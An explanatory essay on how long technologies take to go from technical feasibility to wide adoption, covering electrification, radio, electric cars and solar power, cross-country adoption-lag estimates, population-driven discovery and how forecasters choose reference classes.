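# How long new technologies take to be adopted, and whether discovery keeps pace with population

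## When a technology can be built and when it is widely used

Technology forecasters estimate when a new technology will exist and when it will be widely used. The two dates can be decades apart. Michael Faraday made an electric generator in 1831, but American factories did not get most of their power from electric motors until about 1919. Since the 1950s, economists have measured such intervals in their work on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology among its possible users after its introduction. Growth economists study how fast new technologies appear and whether that pace depends on how many people there are to discover them. Forecasting a technology that nobody has built yet requires both kinds of knowledge.

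The earlier of the two dates is *technical feasibility*, when someone can first build a working version, whatever it costs and even if nobody has a use for it. Wide use comes in degrees, so a forecaster has to specify what level of use counts as wide. Effects on the whole economy may come even later.

### Electric power from principle to productivity

Faraday found in 1831 that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current in the wire. That October, in London, he built a generator on this principle. The Royal Institution's *Michael Faraday's generator* describes a tube 28 centimetres high, wound with insulated wire, and a bar magnet. It worked, so a generator was technically feasible in 1831, but this one could not have run a sewing machine. Inventors spent the next half century improving generators, starting with Hippolyte Pixii, whom Power Magazine credits with the first rudimentary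 dynamo in 1832.

Selling electricity required a distribution network as well as a good dynamo. Thomas Edison's first commercial power station, in Pearl Street, New York, needed about 80,000 feet of conductors under the streets, and the company spent over half a million dollars on the district. Service began on 4 September 1882, but according to the Edison Papers, the scholarly edition of his documents, the company did not charge customers until early 1883, so the first sale could be given either date.

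Factories came next, but they adopted electric motors slowly. According to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a factory first used an electric motor probably in 1883. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, over 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, gives a higher starting figure, 10% in 1900, and a similar final figure, 80% in 1930.

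Much of the delay came from how factories worked. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The first manufacturers to use electricity replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later they switched to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of the product, so this saved less than 1% of that cost.

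The real gain came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. In 1901 an engineer summarising manufacturers' reports cited 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workmen. But unit drive did not become common until after the First World War. It required redesigned machine tools, cheap power from utilities and ideally a new building, and few owners would scrap a working steam plant to make these changes. Economists use the term *complementary investment* for the equipment, skills, infrastructure and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays.

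The effect on the economy showed up in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, by the index numbers that Devine reprints, American manufacturing output rose 64% while hours worked fell 5% and capital rose 8%. *Total factor productivity*, which economists often use as a measure of technology, grows when output rises by more than changes in labour and capital can explain. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that it had grown by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Its growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so they probably shared a cause.

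It is less clear whether electricity alone caused the surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept their workers longer. Total factor productivity measures the growth in output that is left after accounting for the amount of labour and capital used, so it can reflect better workers as well as better machines. David and Wright credit the surge to electrification and the new labour market together.

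### The forecast as a sum

A forecast of wide use has two parts:

**date of wide use = date of technical feasibility + lag**

The lag here is the time between a technology becoming feasible and reaching a level of use the forecaster has chosen. Electric motors supplied half of all factory drive in 1919, which was 36 years after the first factory motor in 1883 and 88 years after Faraday's coil in 1831. Both lags are correct, but each applies only to the kind of event it was measured from. A forecaster who added 36 years to the date of Faraday's laboratory demonstration would have expected electric factories in 1867.

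If a technology already exists, the forecaster only has to estimate when it will be widely used. The usual evidence is a *reference class*, a set of past cases from which the forecaster takes a typical value and its spread. If the technology has not yet been discovered, it is also uncertain when it can be built. Evidence for that estimate includes the *discovery rate*, which is the number of new discoveries or inventions per year, and the factors that raise or lower it.

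People who know a technology well can easily confuse when it can be built with when it will be widely used. The economic historian Paul David (1990) recounts that by 1900 farsighted engineers had already pictured what electricity would do to factories, shops and homes. They were right about what could be built, but only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and it took roughly two more decades to reach half of homes.

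In research comparing countries, *adoption lag* commonly means the number of years between a technology's invention and its estimated arrival in a country. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average at 41 years across 31 technologies, with 51 for the telephone and 49 for electricity. Adding 41 years to an invention date therefore gives the year in which a typical country starts using the technology, before it has spread among the country's people.

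### How use spreads

A technology's spread tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people with technical skill or a taste for risk adopt it first, and the share of users rises slowly. Once the technology is proven and easier to get, most other people follow and the curve steepens. Cautious people adopt last, and the curve flattens towards a *ceiling*, the share of possible users at which adoption levels off, which may be well below 100%. *Diffusion time* is the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the eventual number of users.

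Factory electrification roughly followed this pattern. Electric motors made up well under half of one percent of factory power capacity at the end of the 1880s. Their share rose by less than 5 percentage points in the 1890s, about 20 in the next decade, 28 in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s. The slow growth of the 1890s gave little reason to expect the much faster growth of the next thirty years.

Horsepower does not measure the number of users, though. A print shop with one small motor and a mill with a hundred large ones have both adopted electricity, but the mill has far more horsepower. *Intensity of use* is how much adopters use a technology, and it can lag long after the number of adopters has caught up. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies in their sample about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For the telephone, their estimate works out at about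 28%. The S-curve often doesn't fit measures that include intensity, because people can keep increasing their use of a technology after everyone has it.

Measured adoption therefore depends heavily on what a data series counts. In the same study, the series for 4G mobile networks counts people who live within range of one, including some who have no 4G phone. By this measure, 4G intensity in developing economies is 135% of that in advanced economies, but this doesn't show that 4G is used more there.

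### Discovery, population and two kinds of growth

The first term of the sum, the feasibility date, depends on how fast people discover things. The total discovery rate can rise because there are more people or because each person discovers more. If a population doubles and the number of inventions per year also doubles, the rate *per head*, which is inventions per year divided by population, stays the same.

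Population size may matter more for ideas than for most products because ideas are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Any number of farmers can build ploughs from the same design, even though two farmers can't use the same plough in different fields at once. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use each invention.

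If better technology also lets the land feed more people, the larger population makes more discoveries, which let the land feed still more people. This loop can produce *hyperbolic growth*, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size. In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays constant. In the table, both start at a size of 100 and a growth rate of 1% a year, and the hyperbolic rate rises in proportion to size.

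| Year | Exponential: size | Yearly rate | Hyperbolic: size | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 165 | 1% | 200 | 2% |
| 75 | 212 | 1% | 400 | 4% |
| 90 | 246 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 99 | 269 | 1% | 10,000 | 100% |

The hyperbolic column is 10,000 divided by the years left until year 100, so the formula has no finite value in year 100. Nothing real can grow like that for long, so even if hyperbolic growth describes some stretch of the past well, it must stop fitting at some point. In the early rows, the two columns are hard to tell apart. After 50 years the sizes are 165 and 200, a difference that rough historical estimates could easily blur.

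The loop also assumes that discoveries do not get harder to make. *Research productivity*, the percentage growth in technology per researcher, could fall as people use up the easier discoveries. Just keeping growth steady might then require a growing number of researchers.

### Two disputed claims

Forecasts rely heavily on two claims about this history. The first is that lags are long and slow the effects of every technology. David used this claim to explain the productivity paradox. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David argues that a new regime of production needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation and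 regulation, which typically take decades to put in place. By his figures, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in American manufacturing at the start of the century. Slow productivity growth therefore did not prove that computers had failed, and a surge might still come.

Other economists explained the same years differently. Some thought the statistics were missing real gains, while others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer, or that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to noticeably affect the totals. Saying "every" also generalizes from rather few cases. David and Wright themselves worry about how many inventions are now called "general purpose technologies", a class that is supposed to include the dynamo and the computer.

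There is also evidence that lags have shortened. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took about four decades to reach countries around the world, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days. WIPO uses this history to argue that governments should attend to infrastructure, skills and regulation as well as encouraging invention. The contrast is weaker evidence against David's claim than it seems, because a first user in every country is only the start of diffusion, and David was writing about the point at which factories and offices have reorganized around a technology. That reorganization could still take decades even if the technology reached every country within days.

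The other claim is that discovery has accelerated because the population has grown. Growth economists, including Michael Kremer, use this claim to explain why growth was so slow for most of human history and then sped up. Forecasters use it to project the rate of discovery. They care most about *transformative technology*, meaning technology that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. If the claim is right, discovery loses one source of acceleration when the population stops growing, and technologies become feasible later than the past trend would suggest.

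Non-rivalry gives the population claim a mechanism, and population and technology did rise together over the long run. But over the same period printing and schooling spread, instruments improved, and a growing share of people did research for a living. Any of these changes could have raised discoveries per head, and a larger population could itself have helped cause some of them. If discoveries per head stayed flat while the total rose, that would support the population claim, but if they rose too, population size explains at most part of the increase.

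## Choosing the dates between which a lag is measured

Radio reached 50 million Americans in under ten years if we count from 1920, when the first commercial broadcasting station opened, but in about 35 if we count from 1894, when Oliver Lodge demonstrated a wireless telegraph. Both lags are based on user counts that Gisle Hannemyr assembled from census and industry figures in *The Internet as Hyperbole*. The internet also reached 50 million in under ten years, counting from 1989, when American companies began selling access to the public. It took up to 35 years from 1964, when Paul Baran invented packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data.

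A writer who dates radio from the laboratory and the internet from the first sale can therefore report that the internet spread more than three times as fast. Measured between matching dates, the two spread at about the same speed. Hannemyr was checking a popular claim, published by the US Department of Commerce in 1998, that radio took 38 years and the internet four. The department counted the internet's years from 1993, when the first easy-to-use web browser appeared, and Hannemyr thinks it also relied on a bad count of radio listeners.

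### Matching the dates to the question

Each pair of dates in the table suits a different forecasting question.

| Start | End | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Prototype | How long will this scientific result take to become a device? |
| Prototype | First sale | It works in a laboratory. When can anyone buy one? |
| Prototype | First use in a country | When will this country start using it? |
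| First sale | 10% of users | When will it spread beyond enthusiasts? |
| First affordable version | 50% of users | When will a typical household have one? |
| 10% of users | 90% of users | How long will the old and new technologies coexist? |
| 50% of users | Measured productivity | When will it show up in economic statistics? |

An adoption percentage also needs a stated base, such as all households or eventual users. If a technology levels off at 60% of households, it reaches half of its eventual users at only 30% of households. Researchers also have to choose the threshold. University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*, for example, treats an energy technology as fully commercial at 20% of total market capacity.

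For consumer goods, the most useful start date is often when the first affordable version appeared. Fink and colleagues date the car from 1885, but petrol cars became widely affordable only with Ford's Model T of 1908, according to the US Department of Energy's *The History of the Electric Car* (2014). Measuring from 1885 adds 23 years in which few people could afford one.

The later end points can be decades away. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks allows 10 to 20 years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. These figures are rules of thumb from a long career, not measurements. His example is the self-driving car. He first saw one in a 1987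 talk, which showed it driving on a motorway near Munich. In 2026 the ride company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 such cars in San Francisco. The lag from prototype to first use has therefore ended in the United States, but the lag from prototype to 10% of cars being self-driving is still running after 39 years.

Researchers can also disagree about speed because they chose different pairs of dates. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) followed energy technologies from invention to widespread deployment and found times from 20 to almost 70 years. Benjamin Sovacool argued in 2016 that energy transitions can be quick. His ten cases, summarised in Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?*, took between 1 and 16 years. France's switch to nuclear electricity, for example, took roughly a decade. But France was installing a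 technology that already existed, so that decade leaves out the years of invention and development that Gross's figures include. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016), a reply to Sovacool, addresses the problem of comparability. A government planning to install a proven technology can learn from Sovacool's cases, but Gross's are closer to the situation of one funding a laboratory.

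### Dating the electric car and solar power

Fink and colleagues date the electric car from 1973, when General Motors built a prototype for city driving and showed it at a symposium on low-pollution engines. They date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954. Their average adoption lags are 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power, so the average adoption year for both is 2010.

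Changing the start date changes these lags year for year. The researchers fit a curve to each country's use of a technology, and the timing of the curve depends on the logarithm of *t* − *τ* − *D*, where *t* is the calendar year, *τ* the year of invention and *D* the lag. The researchers can estimate the arrival year, *τ* + *D*, from the data, but they have to choose the invention year to get the lag. If they had chosen an invention year ten years earlier, the arrival year would stay the same and the lag would be ten years longer. The lag from any other starting year can therefore be found by subtracting that year from 2010.

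| Starting event | Year | Years to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Electric car** | | |
| William Morrison's car, Iowa | about 1890 | 120 |
| General Motors prototype (Fink and colleagues) | 1973 | 37 |
| Tesla announces a car with a range over 200 miles | 2006 | 4 |
| Nissan Leaf goes on sale in the US | late 2010 | 0 |
| **Solar power** | | |
| Edmond Becquerel observes the photovoltaic effect | 1839 | 171 |
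| Bell Labs silicon cell (Fink and colleagues) | 1954 | 56 |
| The Vanguard 1 satellite flies with solar cells | 1958 | 52 |

There is a good case for dating the electric car from 1890. Morrison's car carried six people at up to 14 miles an hour, and by 1900 about a third of the vehicles on American roads were electric. The US Department of Energy describes the 1973 prototype in nearly the same words as Fink and colleagues, but only as one example of carmakers returning to an old idea when oil became expensive. Fink and colleagues date petrol cars from 1885, so treating both kinds of car alike would mean dating electric ones from around 1890.

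120 years is a poor measure of how long people took to adopt electric cars. Americans took them up within about ten years and then abandoned them. In 1912 a petrol car cost $650 and an electric roadster $1,750, and by 1935 electric cars had almost disappeared. The 120 years cover an adoption, a collapse and a second start with better batteries. A forecaster who wants to know how long a revived technology takes could reasonably start from 1973. But the electric cars of that decade typically went only 40 miles on a charge, so someone who wants to know how long buyers took to accept a car that could replace a petrol one should start much later.

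The first adoption of electric cars was also small. *The First* (Chan, 2009) puts the total number of American cars in 1900 at a little over 4,000, while CleanTechnica's *38% Of American Cars Were Electric In 1900* (2018) counts 33,842 electric cars alone. These figures can't both be right, but on either count most transport still relied on horses. Although a third of cars were electric, only a tiny share of potential users had one.

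The end date of 2010 has problems too. The study's data on electric cars begin in 2010, so the estimated arrival may partly reflect when the records start. The lag also varies suspiciously little between countries, with a standard deviation of one year, compared with ten for solar power. A stricter end point, such as 10% of sales or 10% of cars on the road, would give a much longer lag. Electric cars and trucks had reached neither level in the US by 2023, fifty years after the prototype, when they made up 7.6% of vehicle sales (Roos 2024).

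The lag for solar power is about the same whether it is measured from the laboratory cell or from the first satellite to use one, but measuring from the discovery of the underlying principle triples it. The choice of start date also affects comparisons within the study, because Fink and colleagues date mobile networks from their public or commercial launch. They date 4G from its 2009 launch in Norway and find an average lag of 2 years. The lag for solar power is 54 years longer, partly because it includes the time from laboratory to market, which the 4G figure leaves out.

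### Inventions that came late

All of these lags start after someone has made a discovery or built a device. Sometimes the materials and the need for an invention exist long before anyone thinks of it. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls such inventions "ideas behind their time". They matter to anyone who predicts feasibility from when components will be ready, such as the year batteries will be light enough, because the invention may come years later.

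The wait between an invention becoming possible and being made is usually short. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, describes how Brian Potter used the language model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not. Aeroplanes needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, so powered flight was possible from the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came long after they were possible. A language model's answers are only a rough guide, because whether an invention was possible often depends on a minor part.

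Some people think the Romans could have had steam power because of Hero's engine, a steam-driven spinning ball from the first century. Jason Crawford's *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, cites an estimate that James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque than Hero's. Crawford argues that showing an invention could have come earlier requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process.

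The bicycle only partly passes that test. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. French makers were fitting pedals by the 1860s, John Starley produced the first commercially successful chain-driven model in 1885, and John Dunlop introduced inflatable tyres in 1888. Crawford (2019) points out that wood and iron tyres were ancient. But Drais's machine reportedly also had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential to reduce friction. The bicycles of the 1880s had further requirements, including vulcanised rubber, which dates from 1839, and probably light, precise, affordable chains.

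The evidence about demand is mixed. A French mathematician set out the advantages of a carriage without horses in 1696, and inventors built several in the following century, so some people wanted one. Drais's machine was a fad in 1818 and 1819, but it fell out of fashion after riders got hurt and pedestrians objected. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* also cites its weight and the shortage of hard roads. Crawford thinks roads mattered less, because they improved mainly after cyclists had started asking for better ones. A crude running machine could perhaps have appeared a century earlier, but a practical bicycle probably wasn't possible until well into the nineteenth century.

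The flying shuttle is a clearer case of a late invention, because the materials and the market for it had both existed for centuries. John Kay's 1733 device sped up weaving by adding only some wood and string to existing equipment. He used it on wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Weavers who feared for their work drove him out of the country, but competitors copied the device at once, which is good evidence of demand.

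A device can also be invented before there is much use for it. Francis Ronalds demonstrated a working telegraph to the Royal Navy in 1816, but the navy saw no advantage over semaphore. Demand came later, when railways needed signals to stop trains colliding on single tracks. Fink and colleagues date the telegraph from 1835, so counting from 1816 instead would raise its average lag from 51 years to 70.

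Crawford would not be surprised if a commercial product came a decade or more after the technology that enabled it, or two or three decades after a scientific discovery. He expects shorter gaps where there are more educated people and more research funding, so the centuries before the flying shuttle are a poor guide to gaps today.

### Technologies that never spread

A study of lags can include a technology only if it spread. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that are widely used in rich and poor countries alike, so steam cars are not in their data. By CleanTechnica's figures, 40% of American cars in 1900 ran on steam, more than ran on electricity or petrol. But steam cars could take 45 minutes to start in cold weather and needed regular refills of water, and they never came into wide use. Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through low-pressure tubes, is a less certain example of a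 feasible technology that didn't spread, because nobody has shown that a full-scale line would work. According to Brooks, all the companies formed to commercialise it have closed.

Leaving out technologies that never reach wide use makes forecasts too early and too confident. Suppose ten technologies become feasible. Seven reach wide use, after 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50 years, and three never do. A researcher who studies only the seven finds a median lag of 30 years and a 57% chance of wide use within that time. For all ten, the chance of wide use within 30 years is 40%, and it takes 35 years for half of them to reach it.

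It may also be too early to call a technology a failure. In 1935 the electric car seemed as complete a failure as the steam car. A sensible forecast therefore estimates both the chance that a technology ever spreads and how long it will take if it does. Published lags help only with the second estimate.

### Checking a quoted lag

- What event starts the clock? In a comparison, is it the same kind of event for every technology?
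- What event ends it? If the end is a percentage, what is it a percentage of, and in which country?
- Is it the same product at both dates, or did an earlier version die out in between?
- Could the data have shown an earlier arrival, or do the records begin too late?
- How did the researchers choose the technologies, and how many similar ones failed?
- Does the forecast add the lag to the kind of event from which the researchers measured it?

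## Taking a typical lag from the historical record

After choosing a pair of dates, a forecaster needs to find out how long other technologies took to get from one to the other. Economists have estimated over a thousand lags between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and reports an average lag of 45 years. The 41-year average from Fink and colleagues comes from a later version of the same method.

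The arrival years used in these averages are estimates. National statistics often begin after a technology has arrived, so the economists infer the arrival year from how its use later grew.

### Working back to an arrival year

The method starts from yearly data on how much of a technology a country uses, such as its steamship tonnage or number of telephones. Use rises as the economy grows and as the technology improves everywhere. After allowing for both, the economists look at how quickly growth in use slows down.

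Their model treats a technology as a growing collection of production methods. Soon after the technology arrives, each additional method makes a big difference to productivity. Once a country has fifty methods, one more adds little. Use therefore climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a draft of the same paper, express this as an equation, shown here without its error term:

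**m = b₁ + y + b₂t + b₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)]**

In this equation, *m* is the logarithm of the amount in use, *y* the logarithm of national income, *y − l* the logarithm of income per person, *t* the year and *T* the arrival year. *b₁* sets the country's general level of use, *b₂* sets its steady trend, and *b₃* depends on how readily buyers switch between technologies. The economists took the 0.3 from data on price markups and the 0.7 from labour's share of income.

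The arrival year affects the curve through ln(*t − T*), where *t − T* is the number of years since arrival. That number grows by 10% a year when a country has had the technology for 10 years, but by only 2% a year after 50. The technology therefore probably arrived recently if use is rising steeply but its growth is slowing fast, and probably arrived long ago if use follows an almost straight line.

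Comin and Hobijn first fit the equation to the United States, whose data they trust most, to get *b₂* and *b₃*. They keep these two values for every other country and search for the *b₁* and *T* that best fit its series. Subtracting the invention year from *T* gives the lag.

For steam and motor ships, dated from an American patent of 1788, the method estimates arrival in the United States in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years). Japan had a higher level of use than Argentina, but its curve was steeper, so the method gives it a later arrival.

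### What can go wrong with the estimates

Comin and Hobijn tested their procedure on artificial data generated from their own model, and it recovered the lags to within about two weeks. This shows that the procedure works if countries follow the model's curve, but not whether they do.

The method also assumes that a technology's curve bends in the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, let the bend differ between countries. In 94% of cases they could not reject a common bend. But within a typical technology, the lags estimated with and without this assumption had a correlation of only 0.78, so a country's exact place in the order of adoption is uncertain.

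Some of the arrival years are not years of first use. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 figures imply that electricity arrived in the United States in about 1902, twenty years after Edison opened the Pearl Street power station. They also imply that passenger railways arrived in Britain in about 1931, more than a century after the first regular service there. The British estimate is wrong. Comin and Mestieri, who use similar data, replaced Britain with Germany when fitting their railway curves because they had no figures for the early growth of British railways. The American estimate is easier to defend if "arrival" means the start of sustained growth in use rather than the date of the first customer.

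### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri estimate both the arrival year and the intensity of use from the same curves. A later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity of use shifts it down.

An earlier version of their paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), compares ships with personal computers. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lies 131 years to the right of Britain's, but Vietnam's curve for computers is only 11 years to the right of America's. The vertical gap, however, was larger for computers. Relative to the size of their economies, Britain used about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States used about 5 times as many computers as Vietnam.

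The 2017 version finds the same pattern across 25 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag is 42 years, and non-Western countries use the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the differences between countries in when technologies arrive have narrowed, while the differences in how intensively they are used have widened.

Comin and Mestieri use this pattern to explain why incomes diverged. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In a growth model with their estimated lags and intensities, the gap widens by a factor of 2.9, about three quarters of the real increase. The late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and their low intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

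Rich countries may use more technology because they are rich, and the model allows for this by assuming that use rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri Ferrer instead estimated that relationship from the data, the share of the divergence that technology explained fell from 80% to 67%. They do not explain why poor countries use technologies less, though they mention possible causes such as taxes, interest groups that block a technology, and shortages of roads or credit.

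### The lags for 31 technologies

Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, solar power and wind power. The median lag is 36 years, five years below the average. The 10th percentile is 7 years and the 90th is 81.

The table gives the lags in years for eleven of the technologies. The last column shows how many countries' estimates passed the researchers' quality test, out of all the countries with data.

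| Technology | Invention | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Countries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 | 140 | 171 | 25 of 34 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 9 | 49 | 91 | 29 of 68 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 | 54 | 92 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 | 54 | 71 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 34 | 66 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 | 59 | 65 | 35 of 62 |
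| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 71 of 73 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 63 of 64 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 | 25 | 33 | 32 of 53 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 43 of 45 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 32 of 54 |

The negative figure for 4G would mean that some countries got it before it was invented. The researchers allow errors of up to ten years in that direction.

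Only 1,275 of the 2,233 country-technology pairs, or 57%, passed the quality test. To pass, an estimate had to be statistically precise and could not date a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn, who applied a similar test, describe three common reasons for implausible results. Some series are too noisy to show a bend in the curve. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war caused the use of a technology to speed up when the model predicts that it should slow down. Other series begin so long after the technology arrived that they cover only the flat part of the curve.

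The test removes arrival years that are much too early but not ones that are much too late, which is why Comin and Hobijn's version kept the 1931 date for British railways. This probably raises the average lag. Missing data lower it, because poor countries often lack usable records for the older technologies they adopted slowly. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The tractor lags have a different problem, which is that many of the data series probably begin in 1961, regardless of when the technology arrived. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags for tractors are all 69 years, which puts their arrival in 1961. The same three figures for fertiliser are all 51 years, which also gives 1961. Dozens of countries are unlikely to have got both technologies in the same year. A forecaster who wanted a reference class for farm machinery would do better to leave out the tractor's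 65-year average.

### How much the technology and the country matter

Fink and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in lags goes with the technology and how much with the country. Technology alone accounts for 43.9% of the variation and country alone for 13.6%. The two together account for 71.7%, so the part they share is:

**71.7% − 43.9% − 13.6% = 14.2%**

The influences of technology and country can't be fully separated because different countries have data for different technologies, so part of the variation is shared between them. This shared part is 28% in the paper's text, but in its table 28.3% is the variation that neither technology nor country explains. In Comin and Hobijn's smaller sample, technology alone accounted for 54% of the variation, country alone for 18% and the shared part for 11%, with 17% unexplained.

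The lags in Fink and colleagues' sample have a standard deviation of about 35 years. Knowing the country reduces the typical error of an estimate to about 30 years, knowing the technology reduces it to 23, and knowing both reduces it to 19. So an estimate based on a technology's average lag and the country's usual speed of adoption would still often be wrong by two decades.

A new technology has no average adoption lag yet, so a forecaster has to estimate one from similar technologies. The choice of reference class is therefore the most important decision in the forecast.

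### Choosing a reference class

Suppose that in 2026 a company invents a system that runs thousands of household batteries as one power station, and two forecasters estimate when it will arrive in a typical country. One compares it with digital technologies because it is a computer program. The other compares it with infrastructure because it also needs batteries, meters and grid connections. Both take their cases from Fink and colleagues.

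| Reference class | Average lag of each case, in years | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4G 2, internet 6, 3G 7, 2G 8, personal computers 14, mobile phones 14 | 7.5 | 2 to 14 |
| Infrastructure | Wind power 23, electricity 49, telegraph 51, telephone 51, solar power 56, rail freight 75, rail passengers 78 | 51 | 23 to 78 |

The first forecaster expects the system to arrive in about 2034 and the second in 2077. Their ranges don't overlap. The ranges would be wider if they included the differences between countries. Lags in the software class run from −1 to 19 years, and lags in the infrastructure class from 1 to 122 years, measured from the lowest 10th percentile to the highest 90th.

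The software class is questionable because it contains no software, only devices (personal computers and mobile phones) and networks of masts (2G, 3G and 4G). Moving the three networks to the infrastructure class raises the software median from 7.5 years to 14. It also lowers the bottom of the infrastructure range from 23 years to 2, but the infrastructure median falls only from 51 to 50.

The cases in the table are also not all independent. Passenger and freight trains run on the same tracks, and the three mobile networks are successive versions of one technology. Counting each group of related cases once leaves four cases of software and six of infrastructure.

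Age also complicates the comparison. Most of the infrastructure dates from the nineteenth century, all of the digital technologies date from 1973 or later, and lags have generally become shorter. Wind power dates from 1978, between the personal computer and the internet, and its average lag of 23 years is longer than either of theirs. This suggests that infrastructure is slower even at the same date, but it is only one case. Physical technologies aren't always slow. Kidney transplants, which date from 1954, have an average lag of 14 years.

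A forecaster who can't decide between the classes should ask what the system still needs. In a country where many homes already have batteries and smart meters, the company only has to distribute a program, so the software class fits reasonably well. Where that equipment is missing, the system has to wait for it to be installed, so the infrastructure class fits better. If the forecaster doesn't know which situation applies, the forecast should give a probability for each and keep the two ranges separate, because averaging the two medians gives 29 years, a lag that doesn't resemble any case in either class.

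It also helps to write down the cases before looking up their lags, because with 31 technologies to choose from, it is easy to find a group that supports almost any date.

### Forecasting for a rich country

An average over all countries is a poor guide to any one of them, especially a rich one. Advanced economies make up 12% of the countries in Fink and colleagues' sample but account for 27% of the estimates that passed the quality test, because they have better records. The mix of rich and poor countries behind the 41-year average therefore depends on which countries kept statistics.

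The 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn gives enough detail to separate the groups. In the table, "other OECD" means members of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) other than the United States, Britain and Japan. Lags are in years.

| Technology | All countries | United States | Other OECD | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 54 | 2 | 26 | 68 |
| Electricity | 57 | 20 | 32 | 69 |
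| Cars | 46 | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Internet | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The all-country average lag would predict the telephone's arrival in the United States 52 years too late. No single adjustment would correct the average for every technology, because the American lag is 4% of the average for the telephone, about a third for electricity and cars, and 63% for the internet. It is safest to use the lags of similar countries instead.

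This makes a large difference for the battery system. Comin and Hobijn's data include five of the infrastructure technologies: telephones, electricity, telegraphs, rail freight and rail passengers. The median lag for these five is 57 years across all countries but 34 years in the other OECD countries. A forecaster in Belgium who treated the system as infrastructure would expect it in about 2060, not 2083.

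In the country where a technology originates, the arrival lag can be close to zero, so it is more useful to measure how fast the technology spreads among households. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) has figures going back to 1860 on the percentage of households with technologies such as landlines, electric power, cars, radios, washing machines and refrigerators. A forecaster can read off the years in which a product passed 10%, 50% or 90% of households without a model of how use should grow.

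Unlike the cross-country lags, these series count households, so they leave out intensity of use. They also cover a single rich country, and mostly products that became common enough for someone to keep counting them. Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion* lists the many sources they were compiled from. For dishwashers, refrigerators and several other appliances, the figures from 1992 to 2011 come from the Census Bureau and the earlier ones from a 2005 study by economists, so a sudden jump around 1992 could reflect the change of source.

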